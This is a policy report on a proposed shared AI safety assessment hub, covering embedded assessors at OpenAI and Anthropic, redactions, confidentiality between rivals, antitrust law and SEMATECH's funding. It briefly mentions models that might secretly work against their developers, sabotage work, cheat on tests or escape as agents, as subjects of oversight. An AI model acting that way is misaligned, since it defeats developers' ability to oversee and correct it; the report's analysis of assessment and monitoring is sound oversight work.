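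OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different task. Transluce's is to review OpenAI's tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is more like a contractor than an inspector.

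All four assessors will work under common protocols. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, cooling-off periods and a delay between reporting a problem to OpenAI and publishing it. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company can dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation is reasonable, because a study of training needs different data from a study of monitoring. There is less reason for publication rights to vary, and a hub could settle them once for all its members.

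The table compares what developers may remove and what assessors may tell readers about it.

| Assessment | What the developer may remove | What assessors may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | Nothing about individual redactions |
| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used this right, and how far the findings depended on what it removed |
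| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrow categories agreed in advance | That they disagree with a redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused confirmations limit the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

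A developer can also influence a report without removing any facts. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack while it was being prepared, and also removed non-public data. The investigators said their main conclusions had not changed. Unlike a blacked-out line, a softened sentence gives readers no sign that it was changed. A hub could therefore let members correct factual errors and request specific removals, but leave all other wording to its own staff.

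Publishing both versions of a review would make changes visible. METR (2026) published its original review of Anthropic's February risk report alongside an updated one that reflected changes Anthropic planned to make. An appendix explained the differences.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows how hard redaction can be, because the evidence that would convince a reader could also help a competitor move faster.

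METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The study was separate from the embedded team's work and started earlier. Anthropic gave METR's staff internal measurements of its training runs, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones and interviews with researchers.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was wide, about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR based this conclusion partly on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research,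 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Anthropic let METR publish these overall conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found especially informative. In its statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

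Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is hard to dismiss, because if METR is right that acceleration is dangerous, publishing its causes could increase the danger. But Anthropic would have wanted to keep the same facts secret for commercial reasons alone, so an outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction.

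#### What an outside reader can check

Anyone can check part of the benchmark result by comparing the scores of Anthropic's released models over time, using public benchmarks instead of the company's own index. But Mowshowitz points out that with released models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make the acceleration clear, and outsiders can't rerun those tests until Anthropic releases the models.

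Earlier estimates agree with METR's. About six weeks before, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a later document put it at about 1.7. These figures aren't independent confirmation, because they come from the same company and probably from much of the same data.

METR also reports that Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and readers have good reason to discount it. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Even if the figure is right, the pace of progress has only doubled, so most of the perceived time savings do not result in better models.

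The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is much harder to check, because a reader would need to know what else changed at Anthropic over the same period. The claim about bottlenecks is harder still, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. That analysis matters most for predicting what happens next, because a company whose research has doubled in speed may soon run short of computing power or good ideas, or may double its speed again.

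Readers can judge these claims only by METR's competence and motives. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers, although they give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed disagreements among its staff, which an organisation trying to exaggerate its certainty would have left out. Anthropic's agreement with many of the conclusions is weak evidence for them, because a finding of rapid acceleration embarrasses a company that has called for a slower pace but may also impress investors just before it sells shares to the public.

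A second organisation could check evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and METR used both to examine the report's argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Another trusted body could do the same for METR's own reports and tell the public whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could accredit auditors and revoke their accreditation, and such a body might take on this task.

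A hub could probably explain most of its safety verdicts in public, but members would often have to trust its findings about a rival's rate of progress without a full explanation. A report on a model's bad behaviour need not explain how to build a better model, but a report on the causes of rapid progress can hardly avoid it. In its *Frontier Risk Report* on misalignment at four developers, METR said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

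### When the same people serve several rivals

An assessor that works for one developer has to keep that developer's secrets from the public. A shared hub also has to keep each member's secrets from the others, even though the same specialists may work for all of them. METR already faces this problem because it has six people at Anthropic and an agreement to examine OpenAI's largest training run.

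Secrets can pass between developers without anyone stealing a document. A specialist who learns at one company that a training method works will still know that at the next. Asking engineers there whether they have tried something similar gives them a hint. Even the problems the specialist chooses to investigate may reveal what a rival has found.

Developers can protect their secrets by showing a shared assessor less. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it tries to share this information after an internal review when the stakes are high enough. So a hub that serves every developer might see less at each one than an assessor who worked only for that developer. To get deeper access, the hub would have to restrict its own staff, and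 most restrictions reduce the benefit of pooling.

**Separate teams.** Anthropic requires METR's embedded team to keep its work secret from METR colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. If a hub assigned every specialist permanently to one developer, each developer would again have its own queue. In the earlier example with invented figures, the average wait would rise from 1.1 months back to 4. The hub could still share training, software and management. But placing six people at each of four developers would require 24 specialists, about two thirds of METR's staff in the summer of 2026.

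Separation also prevents specialists from using at one developer what they learned at another, though that transfer was one of the reasons to have a hub. A few senior staff could see every team's findings and pass on general warnings, such as a new way models cheat on tests. They would have to remove details of how the first developer trained its model. Removing the developer's name would help less, because with only four or five members, the others could often guess which one it was. These senior staff would also hold more secrets than anyone else in the industry, so members would probably want to approve them individually.

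**Secure rooms.** A hub's staff can work on each member's premises and devices and take nothing away. This protects documents and model weights, but staff will still remember what they saw. Each member also has to build its own secure room, so the hub saves no money on premises, and specialists can't compare two companies' data side by side to look for a common fault. A single secure building with separate areas for each member would be cheaper but more tempting to attackers, who have already targeted METR. METR says they stole a key in 2026 that gave access to public models and later probed its public systems, but it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

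**Breaks between developers.** A specialist could wait to work with a competitor until what they know is out of date. Even short breaks cause significant delays when a hub is busy. In the same queue example, three pooled teams receive 2.4 jobs a month and an average job takes one month. If a team must take a break whenever its next job comes from a different developer, it will need one before two jobs in three, since each developer sends a third of the jobs.

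1. To keep up, the three teams must spend less than 3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 months on the average job, including any break.
2. A break of *c* months adds an average of 2*c* ÷ 3 months to each job.
3. So 2*c* ÷ 3 must be less than 0.25, which means *c* must be less than 0.375 months, or about 11 days.

Longer breaks make the backlog grow without limit. A break of only about a week brings the average wait back to roughly 4 months, the same as with separate teams, and commercial secrets usually stay valuable for longer than a week. The hub could lose less working time to breaks by keeping teams with one developer for several jobs in a row, or by giving them work on public models during the break. A specialist who took two months off confidential work after each four-month posting would spend a third of their time away from it, but could use those months to design tests for everyone.

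**Limits on later employment.** *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. A former OpenAI employee would wait before assessing OpenAI, and a hub specialist would wait before taking a job at a developer. These rules lengthen the queue only indirectly, by making it harder to hire. Many of the best recruits come from developers, and a hub would lose much of their value for the first year or so if it couldn't use them on the systems they know best. Others might refuse a job that closed off their best-paid alternatives.

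Restrictions on leaving may also be hard to enforce. METR is based in California, which doesn't enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Members could promise not to hire the hub's staff for a time, but such an agreement among competitors raises its own legal problems.

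## What competition law allows

A promise among rival developers not to hire a hub's staff could be illegal, as could several other agreements that a hub might seem to need. Competition law bars rivals from jointly making business decisions that each should make alone. A hub puts rivals in regular contact and gives them reasons to discuss unreleased products. No court is known to have ruled on a safety hub, so most of this section applies rules from other industries. It draws mostly on American law because most frontier developers are American.

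### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts enforce the ban only against unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal in themselves (per se), including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court does not consider the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Most US antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

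Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a case in which a society of professional engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a hub would have a stronger case if it argued that its tests help buyers compare models than if it argued that competition itself is dangerous.

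Both standards apply only if there is an agreement. A developer that delays a model on its own does not break antitrust law, even if its rivals then do the same. But competitors can reach an illegal agreement through a go-between without ever meeting. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and a safety hub could easily become the go-between.

The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue too, but customers and competitors bring most antitrust suits. These private plaintiffs can win three times their losses and collect the whole sum from any one of the companies involved. A sympathetic administration in Washington can't protect a hub's members from suits by states, customers or competitors.

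### Sorting a hub's activities by risk

The ratings below are judgements based mainly on Felstead's analysis and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary from autumn 2026.

| Activity | Risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research | Low | Limits on the research that members do on their own |
| Shared test methods | Low | Tests designed to favour members' products |
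| Incident reports | Low | Details of customers, prices or launch plans |
| Common release standards | Moderate | Vague criteria, or a promise to withhold any model that fails |
| Agreed delays | High | Any binding commitment |
| Promises not to recruit | High | Covering staff who have nothing to do with the joint work |

Felstead thinks testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety tests are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. Mondaq likewise distinguishes exchanging technical warnings from discussing release timing, spending on training or the pace of development, which are much closer to the decisions on which rivals are supposed to compete.

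The low-risk activities can still expose commercial secrets. A testing hub has to know when each model will arrive, so it knows roughly when each member plans to launch. If the hub tells one member that two large models are ahead in the queue, that member learns something about its rivals' plans. The hub could avoid this by giving each member only its own start date.

Members can divide the hub's costs, but they can't agree to add a common safety surcharge to their prices. Felstead gives a similar example, in which two developers promise not to undercut each other so that both can afford safety research. That would be price fixing, however they spent the money. Developers also couldn't agree that one would serve only businesses and another only consumers, even if this avoided duplicated safety work.

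Members may also want to agree on how much each spends on safety. A minimum contribution to the hub leaves them free to spend more. A cap on safety spending would be much harder to defend, because it would stop developers from competing to be safer. This concern is plausible, since in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's economic model, firms that decide jointly do less research than firms that decide separately when little of it spills over to rivals.

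### Promises not to recruit

In a no-poach agreement, employers promise not to recruit or hire each other's staff. Companies that want to hire the same workers are competitors in that labour market, even if they sell different products. The hub is therefore a competitor of any member when both want to hire the same specialist.

Some frontier developers have faced legal action over no-poach agreements before. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call each other's employees. The companies settled, and four of them, including Google, later paid $415 million to end a suit by their technical staff. The department has said since 2016 that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes. In 2022 a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita in the department's first no-poach case to reach a jury, but an acquittal does not prevent employees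 from suing for lost wages.

A narrow promise that supports a legitimate joint project has a better chance of being upheld. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), AMN, a staffing agency, had used Aya, another agency, as a subcontractor to supply travelling nurses, and had made Aya promise not to solicit AMN's employees. The federal appeals court for California and other western states applied the rule of reason because the promise was reasonably necessary to the collaboration, and AMN won.

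On that reasoning, a developer could probably promise the hub not to solicit the specialists assigned to it during their posting and for a few months afterwards. The hub would have to show that, without this promise, it could not risk sending its people into members' offices. The promise should leave the specialists free to apply for jobs themselves. A promise by all members not to hire anyone from the hub or from each other would be much riskier, because it would cover people who had never worked on a joint project and would hold down specialists' pay. An agreement among members on what to pay safety specialists would be similarly risky.

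### The cooperative research statute

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared that antitrust suits were holding back American technology. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), and in 2004 it extended the law to standards bodies. The NCRPA guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and it can reduce the damages, but it does not exempt the venture from antitrust law.

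A research or testing hub could use it as follows:

1. **Check the activities.** The Act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks that jointly designing tests and exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify.
2. **Remove what the Act excludes.** It does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of members' products, or that divide markets. Nor does it cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need. It also excludes most limits on members' other research.
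3. **Sign a contract.** The definition of a joint venture is broad enough to include informal cooperation, but the guarantee of the rule of reason protects only those who make or perform a contract.
4. **Notify the government.** Within 90 days of signing, members may tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what the venture is for. The government then publishes a short notice. Members must also report later changes in membership.

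The rule of reason applies even if members skip notification, but the lower limit on damages does not. Suppose customers prove that a venture cost them $50 million. They could recover $150 million without notification, but only the $50 million, plus interest and legal costs, with it. The lower limit covers only conduct described in the notification. Members can also recover their own legal costs if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

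The Act gives standards bodies similar protection but does not extend it to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI met these conditions, it would be protected, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still need another legal basis for what they agreed there.

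### Business reviews and the missing guidelines

Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review before they start. They describe the proposed conduct in writing and supply supporting documents. The department can reply that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, say that it would, or decline to state its position. It normally publishes the request and the reply.

A favourable letter would help a hub because it would deal with the hub's actual contracts. But it states only the department's present intentions, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Preparing a request also takes work, which is one reason Felstead considers this route more onerous than general guidance.

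Until December 2024, companies could also consult the federal *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume a collaboration was lawful. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for them.

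Few hubs would have qualified for either zone. If three of about five frontier developers formed a hub, only two would remain outside. Nonprofits and universities could count as independent efforts, but only if they had what the research required, which for some safety work means access to the newest models. The guidelines' general rule was more useful to a hub. If an agreement was reasonably necessary to a beneficial joint project, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to it, even if they might otherwise treat that type of agreement as illegal in itself.

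The agencies said they withdrew the guidelines because they relied on outdated policy and did not reflect later case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since begun work on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and respondents asked for protection for AI safety work in several submissions to their public inquiry. No replacement is known to have appeared by early December 2026.

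### The European exemption

The European Union has a more definite rule. Regulation 2023/1066, which runs until 2035, exempts qualifying agreements on joint research and development from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. Felstead quotes its reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets.

For competitors, the exemption applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. All partners must generally have full access to the final results. Partners may not fix prices or, with some exceptions, limit output or sales. If they do, the whole agreement loses the exemption, including the parts about research.

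The members of a hub that served most of the leading developers would probably hold more than 25% of any plausible market for advanced AI models. The hub could still be legal, but its members would have to show that its benefits to consumers outweighed any harm to competition. The rule on access also limits how far a hub could reward its largest contributors. It could give them priority in the testing queue, but withholding research results from smaller members would be risky.

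No-poach agreements are a legal risk in Europe too. In 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a promise not to hire each other's staff.

### Three developers and a common release date

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, set up a hub in the United States. Their next models will be ready on 1 January, 1 February and 1 March.

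Suppose three rival developers split the cost of test methods equally, and their shared hub publishes a test for knowledge of biological weapons that anyone may use. They make no agreement about their products. Courts would very likely apply the rule of reason to this arrangement, and the developers can notify the government of it to limit the damages they might owe.

The hub tests models from developers A, B and C, and reports each result only to the model's developer. If A's model passes and A releases it on 1 January, the competition-law risk is still low as long as the hub doesn't tell B and C when to expect the launch.

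**They adopt a release standard.** All three promise not to release a model until it has passed the test. This restricts their products, which raises the risk and makes the NCRPA's protection doubtful. But A is no worse off than before, and the three can argue that the standard is objective, that an independent body applies it, and that each can release its model as soon as it passes.

**They ask the hub to set a common date.** The hub chooses 1 March. A's model has already passed every test, but A must hold it back for 59 days, and B must wait 28 days. Customers can't use either model in the meantime, and A loses the advantage of having finished first.

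The analysis changes most at this last step, because the developers have agreed to limit output and can no longer say that the delay depends on a fault in any particular model. A court could find the agreement illegal in itself without asking whether the extra weeks made anyone safer. The NCRPA would not help, because it excludes agreements that restrict the distribution of members' products. If A's customers proved losses of $50 million, they could claim $150 million and collect all of it from C, even though C had not delayed anything. Having the hub choose the date would not protect the developers, and the hub could become a defendant too.

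A pause triggered by a failed test is easier to defend than one set by an arbitrary date, but how much easier depends on its design. Felstead assesses four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, although the public may press them to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
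| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to pause when a model fails | High, and possibly illegal in itself |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, under which each pauses if its own or a rival's model fails | High, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that requires the pause | None from the pause itself |

The mutual auditor is the version closest to a hub. Separate contracts don't remove the problem, because one developer's failed test still stops another developer's work. As Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also good evidence of an agreement.

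### The dispute over a waiver

Felstead argues that uncertainty deters even cooperation that is probably legal. A company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and may advise against a joint project even if they would expect to win in court. Felstead wants the antitrust agencies to publish guidance on safety work, and Congress to allow narrow, temporary and reviewable agreements between rivals to limit output.

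One possible model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, in which Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange warnings about cyberattacks or help each other respond to them. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. This exemption could cover incident reports as well as an emergency hub that sends people to help a developer after an attack.

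The argument became public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. He wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety.

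Ferguson was mainly suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said they were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion, not announcing FTC policy. Two Biden-era enforcers also opposed special treatment. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws contain no exemption for AI, while Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate work on safety and security doesn't need one.

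Much of this disagreement disappears once cooperation on safety is separated from a joint slowdown. Lehane and Kanter were defending cooperation on safety, which is probably legal already. A joint slowdown is the hard case, and by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A hub that only does research and testing has little need for such an exemption. Hassabis's proposed standards body, which could coordinate a slowdown, would need either an exemption or a law requiring developers to comply.

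It is hard to tell how much antitrust law deters developers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, but they had commercial reasons to keep unreleased ones private. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that in mid-September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting and none had asked for one. This suggests the law was not their most pressing obstacle at the time, although companies may hesitate to show the authorities a plan that could be illegal.

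Woodward was considering whether to update a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC reassured companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An update could extend that reassurance to sharing reports of jailbreaks or escaped agents. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement probably would not settle questions about release timing or the pace of development.

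Antitrust specialists questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly preferred guidance to an exemption for safety cooperation. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that the panel's most common answer in November was that existing law can handle such cooperation but that guidance or prompt business reviews would help. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought guidance safer than a statute because the agencies can withdraw it when technology changes. The Chamber chose the panel and gave no vote count, so these informed opinions may not represent the profession.

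### Lawsuits and guidance since September

Felstead's warning about private plaintiffs came true within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

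The plaintiffs' main evidence is Amodei's public essay, the support that rival executives expressed the same day, and the employees' petition from July. They will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement rather than a shared opinion, and the companies' continued product launches may weaken their case. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI's case from the others. This procedural decision does not show who is likely to win.

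No known federal antitrust case has targeted AI safety cooperation. The FTC is investigating several AI companies, but over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on corporate use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a reminder of companies' existing obligations and mentions no new protection for cooperation between rivals.

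The White House accord may lead its signatories to think they have more protection from antitrust law than they do. They promised to meet regularly and establish safety standards, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding". But the promise is voluntary, and a president's request does not make it a legal requirement. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by arguing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The signatories face little legal risk if they use their meetings to compare test methods, but the accord will probably not protect them if they discuss when to release their next models.

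## How a hub is staffed, paid for and obeyed

Competition law lets rivals share a laboratory and its costs, but they still have to find staff, money and a reason to act on what the hub tells them. No AI hub has yet had to find these, so the evidence below comes from American chipmakers, nuclear plant operators and stockbrokers, whose shared institutions have run for decades.

### SEMATECH's fees and borrowed engineers

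Fourteen US chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987 because Japanese competitors were overtaking them. SEMATECH worked on better methods and machines for making chips, and its by-laws barred it from selling chips. The members kept their own laboratories and went on competing, much as the members of an AI research hub would.

The consortium's members and the federal government each paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), each member owed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies. A firm with $50 million in sales paid 2% of them, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. For *Federal Research* (1992), the GAO, Congress's auditor, interviewed executives at ten chipmakers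 outside the consortium, and most said their companies were too small to afford the minimum. The GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small firms access to parts of the programme.

Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. They brought current knowledge of chip production and took what they learned back to their companies. Executives at several member companies said that SEMATECH's technology had spread most easily through this kind of personal contact.

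It is unclear whether members sent their best people. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) reported that members would not send them. A year later, GAO found that members' technical representatives rated the secondees as high or very high quality, and almost all of the 19 former secondees it interviewed said they would go again. But the newspaper gave no source, and the representatives were partly judging their own companies' staff.

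The National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* summarises the account of William Spencer, who became SEMATECH's chief executive in 1990. He remembered an engineer whose employer had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". Members became less secretive once they saw that they had been working separately on the same problems. Spencer thought that attracting the best people mattered most and that they would come only if the posting helped their careers. When a company gave staff returning from SEMATECH no promotion, bonus or recognition, the best of them tended to leave for a competitor.

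An AI developer would have even more reason to hold back a senior researcher, because it might release several models during a two-year posting. With a shorter posting, it would lose the researcher for less time, but the researcher would spend a larger share of the posting learning the job. A hub could also interview the people its members offered and refuse some, so that members couldn't meet their obligations by sending whoever they needed least.

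### Why some members left

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, largely on an experimental chip factory. In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH decided that those suppliers needed help more urgently, and within two years its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million to about $130 million, more than half of its 1991 budget.

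Some SEMATECH members objected to subsidising suppliers. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned its original aim of developing better production processes. According to Tech Monitor, Motorola later objected to another change of priorities, after foreign companies joined.

An AI hub would probably face similar disputes, because its members' needs will change as quickly as their models. A developer that joined for biological weapons tests might resent paying for research on models' internal computations. The hub could require every member to fund a core programme and let members choose whether to fund anything else. SEMATECH required two years' notice from departing members, which gave it time to replace their fees.

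SEMATECH also changed who could use its results. At first, members had exclusive use of its discoveries for two years, and suppliers could not sell jointly developed equipment to anyone else for one year. SEMATECH later dropped both rules, although members kept the right to receive new equipment first. The companies that left the consortium complained about the direction of research, and, as Flamm and Wang point out in *SEMATECH Revisited*, those that stayed paid more after federal funding ended in 1996. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in IFP's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) that the consortium failed because members felt cheated by the rule changes and stopped paying.

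IFP makes the sounder general point that a consortium funded mainly by public money can give its results to everyone, but one funded by members' fees has to offer members something that outsiders don't get. A safety hub that published all its test methods would therefore find it hard to rely on voluntary fees alone.

### What SEMATECH did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' total research spending. Spending should have risen if members used SEMATECH to commit one another to research that none would have funded alone, and fallen if it mainly saved them from repeating each other's work.

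They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 US firms classified as semiconductor companies, using data from 1970 to 1993. Six of the firms had been members of SEMATECH. They adjusted for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and conditions that affected the whole industry in a given year. After these adjustments, members' research spending as a share of sales was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower than it would have been outside SEMATECH.

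To turn this into dollars, the economists took a middle value of 1.4 points and multiplied it by the sampled members' 1991 sales:

0.014 × $20.7 billion ≈ $290 million a year

They rounded this to $300 million, or about 9% of the industry's research spending. The total includes the members' fees to SEMATECH, so by this estimate the members cut research in their own laboratories by even more. Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH had mostly helped members avoid duplicating research, and that companies have good reason to pay for such savings without a subsidy.

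The estimate is less reliable than it looks. When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with data from the original study, they found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the published results for two measures. One published estimate, a fall of 1.04 points, should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design chips. Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five years of data, but the estimates still varied widely with the method and the choice of firms. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but did not think this showed what kind of research SEMATECH did or whether it deserved a subsidy.

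If an AI hub had the same effect, members would cut their own safety work after joining. That would save effort where four teams had each been writing the same test, but it would be dangerous if a developer dismissed the people who knew its systems best and relied on a hub that visited now and then. Members could guard against this by agreeing on a minimum amount of in-house safety work as well as a fee.

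### Money and pay for an AI hub

Under SEMATECH's fee schedule, any company with revenue above $1.5 billion would pay the maximum of $15 million, so four of today's frontier developers would provide a useful $60 million a year. After paying the 100 specialists in the earlier endowment example, a hub would have $10 million left for premises and computing power, which is unlikely to be enough. The schedule would also be as hard on newcomers as it was on small chipmakers, while a developer with revenue of $30 billion would pay only 0.05% of it. A flat rate would be fairer, and a rate of 0.1% would raise $100 million if members' combined revenue were $100 billion.

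Revenue or total computing power would be a better basis for a hub's fees than the number of models tested. If the hub charged for each model, members could save money by submitting fewer, and an unreleased model is easier to hide than revenue or computing power. Nuclear operators pay for their inspection body according to how many plants and reactors they have, which they cannot hide.

Matching $60 million in fees would cost the federal government three times the $20 million a year that the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI. Public money would let small developers join cheaply and let the hub publish more, but a budget dispute can cut it off. Spencer considered stable funding essential and valued SEMATECH's place in the president's annual budget. GAO, however, noted that Congress had set no test for when its support should end. It listed the option of lowering the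 government's share a little each year, which would give an AI hub's members time to take over the funding.

An endowment would be more stable than either source, but paying those 100 specialists from one would take about $1.25 billion at the start. A hub could use an endowment to pay its core staff, so that no member could threaten their jobs, and annual fees to pay for computing power, which is easier to cut back.

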